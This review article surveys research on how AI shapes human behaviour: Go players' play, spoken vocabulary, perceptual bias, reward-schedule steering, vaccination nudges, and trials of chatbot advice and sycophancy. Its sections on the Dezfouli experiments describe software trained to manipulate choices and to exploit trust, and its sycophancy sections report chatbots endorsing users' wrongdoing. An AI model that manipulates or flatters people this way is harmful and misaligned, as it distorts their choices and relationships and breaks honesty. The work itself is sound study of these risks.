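- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so a player can't have memorised the right reply. These moves improved too.
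- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line. Those replies also got better.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, as if they had come before 2016. Human play after 2016 still looked about as novel.

These tests make it unlikely that rote copying explains the whole improvement. They can't rule out looser imitation, in which players learn a type of move from the programs and use it in new positions. Players certainly copied to some extent. According to *PGD* (2022), which presents a large dataset of professional games, players' moves matched the programs' choices much more often after 2016, especially in the first 50 moves.

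An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), helps to separate the effect of copying an AI's moves from the effect of having information about why it chose them. It examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between 2014 and 2020. AlphaGo's published games showed players its moves but not the reasons for them. From October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero also showed the estimated chance of winning after each move and how the game might continue.

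Human Go players hardly improved in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of the Go program Leela Zero. They then improved markedly, mostly in the first 50 moves. Professionals doing military service, who couldn't study with the programs, didn't improve. This suggests that players gained more from the programs' explanations than from seeing their moves.

However, the new programs also gave players far more examples. Professionals could ask for the best move in any position, whereas before they had only AlphaGo's published games to study. Soldiers may also have had less time for Go in general. No control group used a program that recommended a move in any position but hid its estimates. If such a group had improved just as much, the estimates would not explain the improvement.

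The timing of AI's influence on professional Go isn't entirely clear. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured "tension", the degree to which the outcome in one part of the board depends on what happens in others. Tension rose over the period and brought professionals closer to the style of strong programs, with a peak in 2016–2019. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory.

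Cerioli and colleagues point out that better Go programs, including Crazy Stone, were appearing around then. They don't show that professionals learned from those programs, which could not yet match the best players. Human players may have been moving in this direction anyway. That possibility doesn't weaken the finding on decision quality, because tension measures style, not strength. But it means that a resemblance between human and machine play doesn't by itself show that one came from the other.

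Professionals had good reason to treat the programs as sources of information, since the programs beat them. Social pressure probably doesn't explain why people played moves that helped them win, although a young player might adopt a fashionable opening because everyone else at her club has.

### How to speak

Words are a good test of imitation because a speaker usually gains nothing practical from saying "delve" instead of "explore". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours. They chose speech because a word in an essay may have come straight from the chatbot. They have since extended the paper with data up to April 2026.

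The researchers used 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word they studied, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined use matched the studied word's use before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The difference after that date is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

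Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released long before it was, they found no such rise. But the effect on "delve" was weaker outside technical subjects, at 9% in a general sample of podcasts, and the word's use fell slightly in sports podcasts.

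A podcast host who uses a word common in ChatGPT's output may have picked it up from a guest or from an article that the chatbot helped to write, without ever using ChatGPT. To test for direct influence, Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", which was randomly assigned to each participant. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present.

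In these descriptions, participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When the researchers later asked them to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's in 63% of cases. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

This experiment provides the best evidence of imitation of all those described here. Neither word was more correct, so the chatbot's choice gave no information about the object. The chatbot had also gone by the time of the test, which removed most of the pressure to go along with it. But the researchers asked participants to describe the new pictures for a possible future player, and "mug" had just worked in a similar game, so participants might reasonably have expected it to work again. The researchers could test this explanation by asking people to talk about their kitchens,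 without anyone having to guess what they are describing.

The experiment had no human partner for comparison. Yakura and colleagues say that the effect is about as large as those in studies of conversations between people, so there is little reason to think that people pick up words more readily from chatbots than from each other. Chatbots differ from human speakers mainly in how many people they talk to. The test also came only minutes after the game, so it doesn't show whether anyone still said "mug" the next day.

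In the podcasts, which covered a longer period, the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the general sample it ended up 35% below the comparison. Newer OpenAI models use the word less, which could explain a return to the earlier level but not a fall below it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once they heard it was a sign of AI writing. Other words that chatbots favour, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. If this explanation is right, people imitate a chatbot's vocabulary most readily when they don't recognise it as the chatbot's.

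### How to judge

People can also pick up a system's errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

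The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the answers in the training data are mostly noise, a system can do well by leaning towards the more common one. In an extreme test, they trained the system on random answers of which 53% were "more sad", and it chose "more sad" for every group. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, it didn't exaggerate the bias.

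Next, a new set of participants did the task with the biased system. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the rounds in which the system's answer differed. But Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the system's answer for that group of faces. Participants started out almost unbiased, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block with the system, their first answers were "more sad" 61.4% of the time.

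The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the system. These people did not exaggerate the original bias, and the participants who saw their answers did not become more biased. To find out whether the answers or their source made the difference, the researchers also showed some participants the system's answers labelled as a person's, and others human answers labelled as an AI's. Both groups became more biased, but less so than people who saw the system's answers correctly labelled. So both the system's larger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI had an effect.

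This looks more like learning from information than yielding to pressure. Participants were free to keep their answers, and nobody told them which answers were right. The researchers had told them the AI was trained for the task. Someone who believes an AI is better at judging faces has good reason to adjust to its answers, though in this case the information was wrong.

Imitation could still explain part of the change, because people may have got used to answering "more sad". To test this, researchers could warn half of the participants that the system is biased towards that answer. Participants who had treated its answers as information should then correct for the bias, while those who were answering out of habit would probably continue. A test a week later, without the system, would show whether the bias lasts.

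The same process can also improve people's judgement. Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate system became more accurate themselves. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

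## Experiments on influence by incentives and nudges

An AI system can influence people by changing when it pays them, without paying them more. Suppose the walking app has $25 to spend on a user this month. It could pay her a dollar after each of her first 25 walks, or pay often at the start and save the rest for days when she seems likely to give up. The total is the same, but the timing may change how much she walks. A schedule like this resembles a nudge because the software changes only how the money is spread over the month.

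Software that controls the timing of rewards has shifted people's choices by about 20 percentage points in laboratory tasks, while messages and small payments have raised flu vaccination rates by about 2 percentage points in health systems.

### Training software to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their steering software in two stages. They first trained a recurrent neural network on records of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict each person's next choice. This network, which they call the learner model, keeps a running summary of what has happened so far.

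They then froze the learner model and trained a second system, the adversary, to control it. At each step the adversary chose what the learner model would receive or see next, and it earned a reward whenever the model behaved as the researchers had specified. This training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with real people.

Finally, the researchers let the adversary run the tasks with new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In two of the three tasks, the learner model tracked each participant's actions and passed a summary of them to the adversary, which used it to choose its next move.

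#### Choosing between two squares

Participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, then saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary set whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer a target square the researchers had chosen in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply make the target pay more often.

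The 157 participants picked the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

This works because a participant sees only the result for the square she picks. The adversary can therefore use up the other square's rewards at moments when she is unlikely to pick it. Q-learning, a standard model of how people and machines learn from rewards, shows the effect in numbers. The model keeps an estimate, Q, of what each option pays. After each choice it moves the estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards the result:

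new Q = old Q + α × (result − old Q)

The result is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.3 and both estimates start at zero, two rewards on the left square raise its estimate to 0.30 and then to 0.51. If the person then picks left three more times without a reward, the estimate falls to 0.36, 0.25 and 0.17, which is still above zero. During those three rounds the software can assign two rewards to the right square, so that both squares have had two rewards but the person has seen only the ones on the left.

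Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations to see what their adversary had learned to do. It typically began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target square, then put rewards there only some of the time, which saved rewards for later with little effect on choices. If the simulated player chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back. With these players, the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

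These tactics depend on an accurate model of the person. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, and it got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but only 58.1% of the time when used against the model trained on human data. The adversary trained on the human data did no better against Q-learners, at 55.2%. A company with records of its users' actual choices could therefore steer them much better than one that relied on a textbook theory of learning.

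#### Withholding a response

In another task, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol, such as an orange circle, but not when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The common symbol appeared in 90% of the 350 rounds. The adversary's goal was to cause mistakes, and it could change only the order of the symbols. It had no information about how each participant was doing.

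People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. It still spread them out, probably because clustering them would have made people more careful.

This result is weaker than the one with the squares. The people who saw a random order had taken part earlier, to supply the training data, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. The difference was also small, about two mistakes in 350 rounds, although an adversary that can only reorder symbols has few ways to cause mistakes.

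#### Investing in a trustee

The last task was a ten-round investment game in which the adversary played the trustee. In each round the participant received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Each unit was worth one cent to the participant.

The researchers trained two versions, one to earn as much as possible for itself over the whole game and the other to leave both players with equal totals.

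The selfish version repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a participant invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage her. The selfish version earned significantly more than either the fair version or a trustee that repaid at random. Its early generosity cost it money and made sense only because of the effect on later investments. Carroll and colleagues describe the same long-horizon incentive in recommenders.

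The fair version also built trust early, because equal totals are impossible when the investor sends too little. If she invests 4 units, she keeps 16, and the trustee has at most 12. If she invests 10, the trustee can return 10 of the 30 units it receives, leaving both with 20. The gap between the players' totals was smaller with this version than with the selfish or random trustee.

The researchers used the same method and the same data about people for both versions. Only the reward signal differed, and it determined whether the software exploited its partners or shared with them.

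### A competition between reward schedules

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the task with the two squares in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Choice architecture, the usual approach to nudging, relies on psychological rules of thumb. A choice architect might reason that first impressions last, and put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. Choice engineering, as Dan and Loewenstein define it, uses a mathematical model of choice instead. A choice engineer could run thousands of possible schedules through Q-learning and keep the one that produced the strongest preference for the target.

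To compare the two approaches, the organisers invited researchers to submit reward schedules. Each entry had 100 rounds to make people prefer one option, with 25 one-cent rewards assigned to each option. Entries in the static track fixed every reward in advance, while those in the dynamic track could adjust rewards in response to the participant's choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and paired each with one entry.

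The published results seem to contradict each other. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. *Beyond intuition*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the results, reports that the best schedule came from a model called CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), which combines the tendencies in its name. Inertia, for example, is the tendency to repeat one's last choice.

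Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that the entry they designed from a psychological hunch beat every other entry in both tracks. People chose their entry's target 69.8% of the time, about five points more than with the best static schedule.

The two papers probably rank different entries. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier write-up by the organisers as an account of the static track, and their winning entry was dynamic. If so, a good mathematical model is the best guide when the designer must plan everything in advance, but a simple rule that reacts to the person can do better.

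#### How the winning entry worked

The rule assumes that people are drawn to patterns. At first, every second pick of the target earned a reward. From round 12, every third pick did, then every fourth, then every fifth, and later the gaps shortened again. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only once she had gone back to the target for a while. The rule mostly assigned the other option's rewards to rounds when she was likely to pick the target, and left the rest until the end.

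The 262 people who faced this rule collected about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. On average, roughly 19 came from the target and six or seven from the other option. Dividing those totals by the average number of picks gives a reward rate of about 27% for the target and 22% for the other option. The participants' preference for the target was therefore a fairly sensible response to the rewards they had seen, although those rewards were misleading because both options had the same number available.

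The preference also reduced their earnings. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, while the rest earned 24.6. Those who kept exploring could find the rewards that the rule had left until the end. But the difference was worth only about three cents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave with much more money at stake.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues attribute their result to the attraction of patterns, but their rule also gave rewards early and hid the other option's rewards. The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues learned to do both, and it achieved practically the same result in the same task, though nobody had designed it to produce regular patterns. A better test would keep the number and approximate timing of the rewards but scramble the pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether people liked the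 pattern itself, the ability to predict rewards, or a feeling of control.

### Small payments for flu vaccination

Flu vaccination is a harder test because the person has to accept an injection and may already have firm views about it. In *Effects of Lottery Incentives for Influenza Vaccination*, Moran, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2026) randomised 57,579 adults who had an appointment coming up in the 2021–2022 flu season. One group received no message, another got a simple reminder, a third was offered $1 in cash, and a fourth was offered a scratch-off lottery ticket worth up to $5,000.

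Contact of any kind raised vaccination at the appointment by 2 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. Over the whole season the gain was 1.5 points, so some of the extra patients would probably have got the vaccine later anyway. The effects of the reminder, the dollar and the ticket did not differ significantly. Offering a dollar for a flu shot also reminds people to get one, and that reminder may account for the offer's whole effect.

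#### Finding the patients who respond

An average can hide large differences between people. A lottery ticket might delight some patients and leave others cold. But nobody can observe the ticket's effect on a particular patient, because she either gets the offer or she doesn't. Researchers can only estimate the effect for patients who share certain characteristics, a quantity called the conditional average treatment effect:

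τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is 1 if the patient would get vaccinated if she received the offer and 0 if she would not. Y(0) is defined the same way for the case without the offer. The variable x stands for characteristics such as her age, and E means the average over everyone who shares those characteristics.

A causal forest estimates this by averaging the results of many decision trees. Each tree divides the patients by one characteristic at a time, for example into those under 60 and those over 60. It looks for groups that differ in how much the offer changes their vaccination rate. An ordinary decision tree would look for groups with different vaccination rates, but a group with a high rate may consist of people who would have come anyway. Researchers build each tree from a random part of the data, usually using some patients to choose the groups and others to measure the effects.

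Moran and colleagues applied this to patients' health records and data about the areas where they lived. The quarter of patients predicted to be most responsive were three to four times as likely to respond to an incentive as the quarter predicted to be least responsive. The effect of the reminder varied much less.

The benefit of targeting incentives at the most responsive patients can be smaller than it seems. Suppose an incentive raises the vaccination rate by 3 percentage points in the most responsive quarter of patients, 1 point in the least responsive quarter and 2 points in the rest, while a reminder raises it by 2 points in every group. A hospital that offered incentives to the most responsive quarter and sent everyone else a reminder would raise its overall rate by 2.25 points. Reminders alone would raise it by 2 points, so targeting would add one vaccination for every 400 patients.

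Moran and colleagues also looked for responsive patients after the trial ended. To find out whether targeting helps, a hospital would have to use the forest to choose who gets an incentive, and compare the outcome with that of sending everybody reminders.

### Choosing a message for each patient

Researchers at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, designed a trial of this kind for messages. It grew out of a 2020 "megastudy", a trial that compares many interventions at once, which tested 19 messages about flu shots. The messages raised vaccination rates by 2.1 percentage points on average. A later machine-learning analysis suggested that different groups of patients responded better to different messages. If each patient had received the best message for their group, the gain could have been up to three times as large as with randomly assigned messages.

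Estimates like this can be too optimistic, because the best-looking message in a group may have been lucky. Suppose 12 messages work equally well, and 1,000 patients of a certain type receive each one. If the true vaccination rate is 27%, the observed rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 12 will be about 2.3 points above the true rate, which is as large as the megastudy's whole effect. The Geisinger team both trained and tested its algorithm, according to the statistical analysis plan (2025) for the new trial. Testing can reduce the problem, but patients in 2020 were living through a pandemic and may have responded differently from patients four years later.

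The entry for the new trial in the AEA RCT Registry, *A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations* (2024), sets out four groups, with 90,000 patients planned in total:

- 15,000 would get no message beyond Geisinger's standard communications.
- 25,000 would get a simple message encouraging them to have a flu shot.
- 25,000 would get the most effective message from the megastudy, which told patients that a vaccine was "reserved" for them.
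- 25,000 would each get whichever of 12 messages the algorithm predicted would work best for them.

The comparison between the last two groups matters most because it tests whether the algorithm improves on the best single message. A higher vaccination rate than in the group sent nothing might only show that messages work, which researchers already knew. The researchers expected a vaccination rate of about 25% without a message and 27% with one. They chose the group sizes to give an 80% chance of detecting a further difference of 1.1 percentage points. If personalisation tripled the effect, to about six points, the trial would almost certainly detect it.

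A study with a similar description has since appeared in *Nature*. МирТесен's *Nature*, a short Russian news item, describes an American experiment with more than 90,000 patients that tested whether AI can use personalised messages to persuade people to change their habits. Its headline claims that AI effectively motivates patients to get vaccinated. This may well be the Geisinger trial, since the country, size and subject match, but the item doesn't name the health system. The headline would also be true if the personalised messages had beaten only the group that got no message, so it doesn't establish whether they worked better than other messages.

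One trial gives some reason to expect the difference between messages to be small. Kaiser Permanente's *Email reminders that the flu vaccine protects the heart did not increase* (2025) reports that, in a trial with 3.6 million members, an email about the vaccine's benefits for the heart did no better than a routine reminder. However, everyone in a group got the same email. If the heart message worked on some people and put others off, the average would not show this, and an algorithm could still do better by choosing which of the two emails to send each person.

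### Why effects are larger in the laboratory

The table compares the main results. The figures for vaccination without a message follow from the reported increases.

| Study | Outcome | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Choices of the target square | 50% (assumed) | 70% |
| Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | Choices of the target option | 50% (assumed) | 69.8% |
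| Moran and colleagues | Vaccination at the appointment | about 25% | about 27% |
| 2020 megastudy | Vaccination | about 42% | about 44% |

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues make the gap look even wider. They report an effect size, measured as Cohen's d, of 1.16 for their rule. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals. They contrast this result with a meta-analysis of nudges that found an average d of 0.04 (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.14) after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of successful studies to be published more often than failures.

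Part of that contrast comes from how they measured the effect. The d of 1.16 uses each person's average over 100 choices, which removes much of the random variation. For a single choice, going from 50% to 69.8% is a d of about 0.4. The two-point rise in vaccination is a d of about 0.05, which is typical of nudges. By this measure, the laboratory effect is roughly eight or nine times as large as the vaccination effect, instead of nearly thirty.

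Most of the remaining difference probably arises because the participants had no prior preference between the squares and cared little which one they chose. In the flu trial, about 25 of every 100 patients would have had the shot at their appointment without any message, and 73 did not have it even with one. If the messages deterred nobody, they changed the outcome for only the other two.

The laboratory software also controlled nearly everything participants knew about their options, but a patient can ask her doctor and may remember feeling ill after last year's shot. The software had 100 chances to influence each person and could adjust after every choice, whereas a health system that sends one message before an appointment cannot try again.

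The actions also differ in difficulty. Clicking on one square is as easy as clicking on the other, but a vaccination takes time and may hurt. A message can help a patient who forgot, but it does little for one who is afraid of needles. *Nudge or tax?*, an opinion column in The Business Times, makes a similar point about identifying what keeps people from acting, and cites an estimate that a reminder increases flu vaccination more than a full subsidy would. That is plausible if most of the people who could be persuaded have forgotten about the vaccine rather than found it too expensive.

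No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. HeartSteps, which sent repeated prompts and increased steps by an estimated 14%, falls somewhere in between. In the step-payment trial by Bachireddy and colleagues, a flat rate worked much better than a rising one, which suggests that timing matters outside the laboratory too.

A two-point effect can still be worthwhile, because it means 20,000 more vaccinations among a million patients and a text message costs very little. Some patients may object, however, to an algorithm using their health records to choose their messages. The 20-point effects are more relevant to services that make people many small offers and record every response, as ride-hailing apps do with drivers. But drivers care about their pay, and they can compare experiences, which the people choosing between squares could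 not do.

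## Trials that measure wellbeing and relationships

A health system can count every extra flu shot as a success because there is good evidence that the vaccine helps most people who get it. Advice about a job or a marriage is harder to evaluate. A user who confronts her boss on a chatbot's advice may get a better job or lose the one she has, so researchers have to find out how she is doing afterwards.

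Trials that measure wellbeing and relationships mostly find small effects. In the largest, three quarters of people followed a chatbot's advice, but a few weeks later their wellbeing was no higher than that of people who had chatted about their hobbies. The clearest harm is that chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel make people less willing to apologise. Chatbots can relieve loneliness, but the best evidence for this covers little more than a week.

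### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. Participants picked health, careers or relationships as their topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss a problem in that area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes or, in the control group, to talk to it about their hobbies and interests. They measured wellbeing before the conversation, right after it and two to three weeks later, using a single score that combined several questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and depression.

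About 95% of participants came back for the last survey. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, because the chatbot also offered tips about hobbies. Discussing a problem raised the share by only 16 percentage points. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most serious problems said they had followed the advice.

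Right after the conversation, wellbeing was 0.09 points lower among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had discussed a hobby, after adjusting for their starting scores (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Luettgau and colleagues attribute this in one place to advice making people feel worse and in another to hobby talk cheering them up. We can't tell from the trial which is right because everyone talked to a chatbot. By the last survey the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), and both groups were roughly back to their starting scores.

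The researchers checked whether a few people got much worse by using short screening tests for depression and anxiety, which have thresholds for clinical concern. Between 6% and 8% of participants got markedly worse or crossed a threshold, but the rate was similar whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

Some of the chatbots had access to the participant's personal details. People who used these chatbots followed the advice slightly more often than people whose chatbot lacked the details (77.7% of the time compared with 73.6%), and had slightly higher wellbeing at the last survey. Their wellbeing was still no higher than that of the hobby group.

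The researchers also ran a filter that caught potentially harmful replies and had the model write new ones. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under closer supervision than most, in a single conversation, and did not focus on people in distress.

### Why following advice and benefiting can separate

A chatbot may recommend something the user was going to do anyway, such as calling her sister. She can truthfully report that she followed the advice, even though the advice changed nothing. Other advice changes what people do but is too minor to affect a broad measure of wellbeing. Going to bed half an hour earlier may be sensible, but a person's wellbeing also depends on her rent and her mother's health. Some advice, such as retraining for another career, takes longer than three weeks to help. Participants may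 also have said they followed advice when they hadn't, since nobody checked.

People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't, by 0.11 points at the last survey. Suppose the advice caused all of that improvement. Discussing a problem led about 16 more people in every 100 to follow advice, so it would raise the group's average wellbeing by:

0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02 points

The trial could not have detected a gain that small, because its margin of error was about 0.05 points. Its result is good evidence against a large average benefit but does not rule out a slight one.

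Even 0.02 points may overstate the effect. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. In the hobby group, people who followed the chatbot's tips also improved by 0.17 points more than those who didn't.

Users' own ratings are not conclusive evidence that the advice helped, either. When the researchers asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The difference was almost the same for advice about hobbies. A company that measured how many users followed its chatbot's advice, or how many said it helped, could report high figures without having improved its users' lives.

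### Four weeks with ChatGPT

One conversation may be too little to help or harm anyone. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, therefore asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person a way of talking to it and a type of topic:

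- The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral and professional voice, or in a more expressive and emotionally responsive voice.
- Participants talked about anything they liked, about a personal subject such as what they were grateful for, or about an impersonal one such as how history shaped technology.

This gave nine combinations. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (feeling a need for it and distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life).

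On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

#### Effects of the assigned conditions

The table shows the main differences between assigned conditions at the end of the month. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the dependence scale from 1 to 5. All six differences are statistically significant but very small.

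| Condition | Compared with | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice | Text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice | Text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics | Topics of their choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

These figures suggest that a warm, expressive voice makes people less dependent than plain text does, contrary to what one might expect. People who used the expressive voice may also have socialised a little more than those who used text, although that difference was not significant.

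However, the figures compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot, and the assigned condition affected how much time they spent. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. At six minutes a day, the comparison therefore matches unusually keen text users with typical users of the expressive voice. If keener users tend to be lonelier or more dependent for other reasons, this makes the voice look better than it is. Adjusting for time thus weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

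#### Correlations with time spent

Fang and colleagues set a minimum of five minutes a day, but participants decided how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less and showed more problematic use. The voices' apparent advantages over text also faded among heavier users.

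These correlations held after the researchers allowed for differences at the start of the study. But they don't show that the extra time caused the harm. If a participant's partner moves out in the second week, she may become lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT more, all for the same reason. A trial that assigned some people to five minutes a day, others to forty and others to none would give much better evidence of whether extra time causes harm.

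### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with friends and relatives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots tell these people they were right and how that affects them.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear position. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. In one case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

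The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. When the models took a clear position on a statement, they approved 47% of the time. A typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 statements, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set.

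#### Willingness to repair a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

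People who got approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people who got disapproval, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. When they wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Neither the reply's stated source (a person or an AI system) nor its tone (warm or machine-like) made a significant difference.

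The approving chatbot may not have left people worse off. Readers had blamed the writer in the imagined quarrels, but nobody judged who was at fault in the real ones. A woman whose brother stole from her, for example, may be right to wait for him to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check whether the relationships later suffered.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite, rather than from approval making them stubborn.

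#### Why people preferred it

Participants rated the approving replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to return to it, presumably because people like to hear they are right. Many also described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Someone who thinks they have already heard an impartial opinion has little reason to seek another. If a developer trains a model on users' ratings, the training also rewards sycophancy, because users rate approving replies more highly.

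#### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study with the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

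People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, and their general mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

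This drop in satisfaction was not one of the study's main outcomes, so it needs to be replicated. The group without a chatbot completed surveys only at the beginning and end of the study, not the weekly ones that tracked social satisfaction. The result therefore shows that a flattering chatbot was worse than a neutral one, but not that it was worse than no chatbot.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the same researchers found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This somewhat supports the idea that disapproval explains part of what Cheng and colleagues found. But blaming the other person is not quite the same as thinking oneself right, so both results can be true.

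Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often called it objective, so some people apparently notice which chatbot is more impartial when they can compare them side by side.

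### How long relief from loneliness lasts

Several studies find that chatbots make people feel less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly, and YouTube, video games and social media did little. Freethink's *AI chatbots may ease the world's loneliness* reports that the effects lasted over a week.

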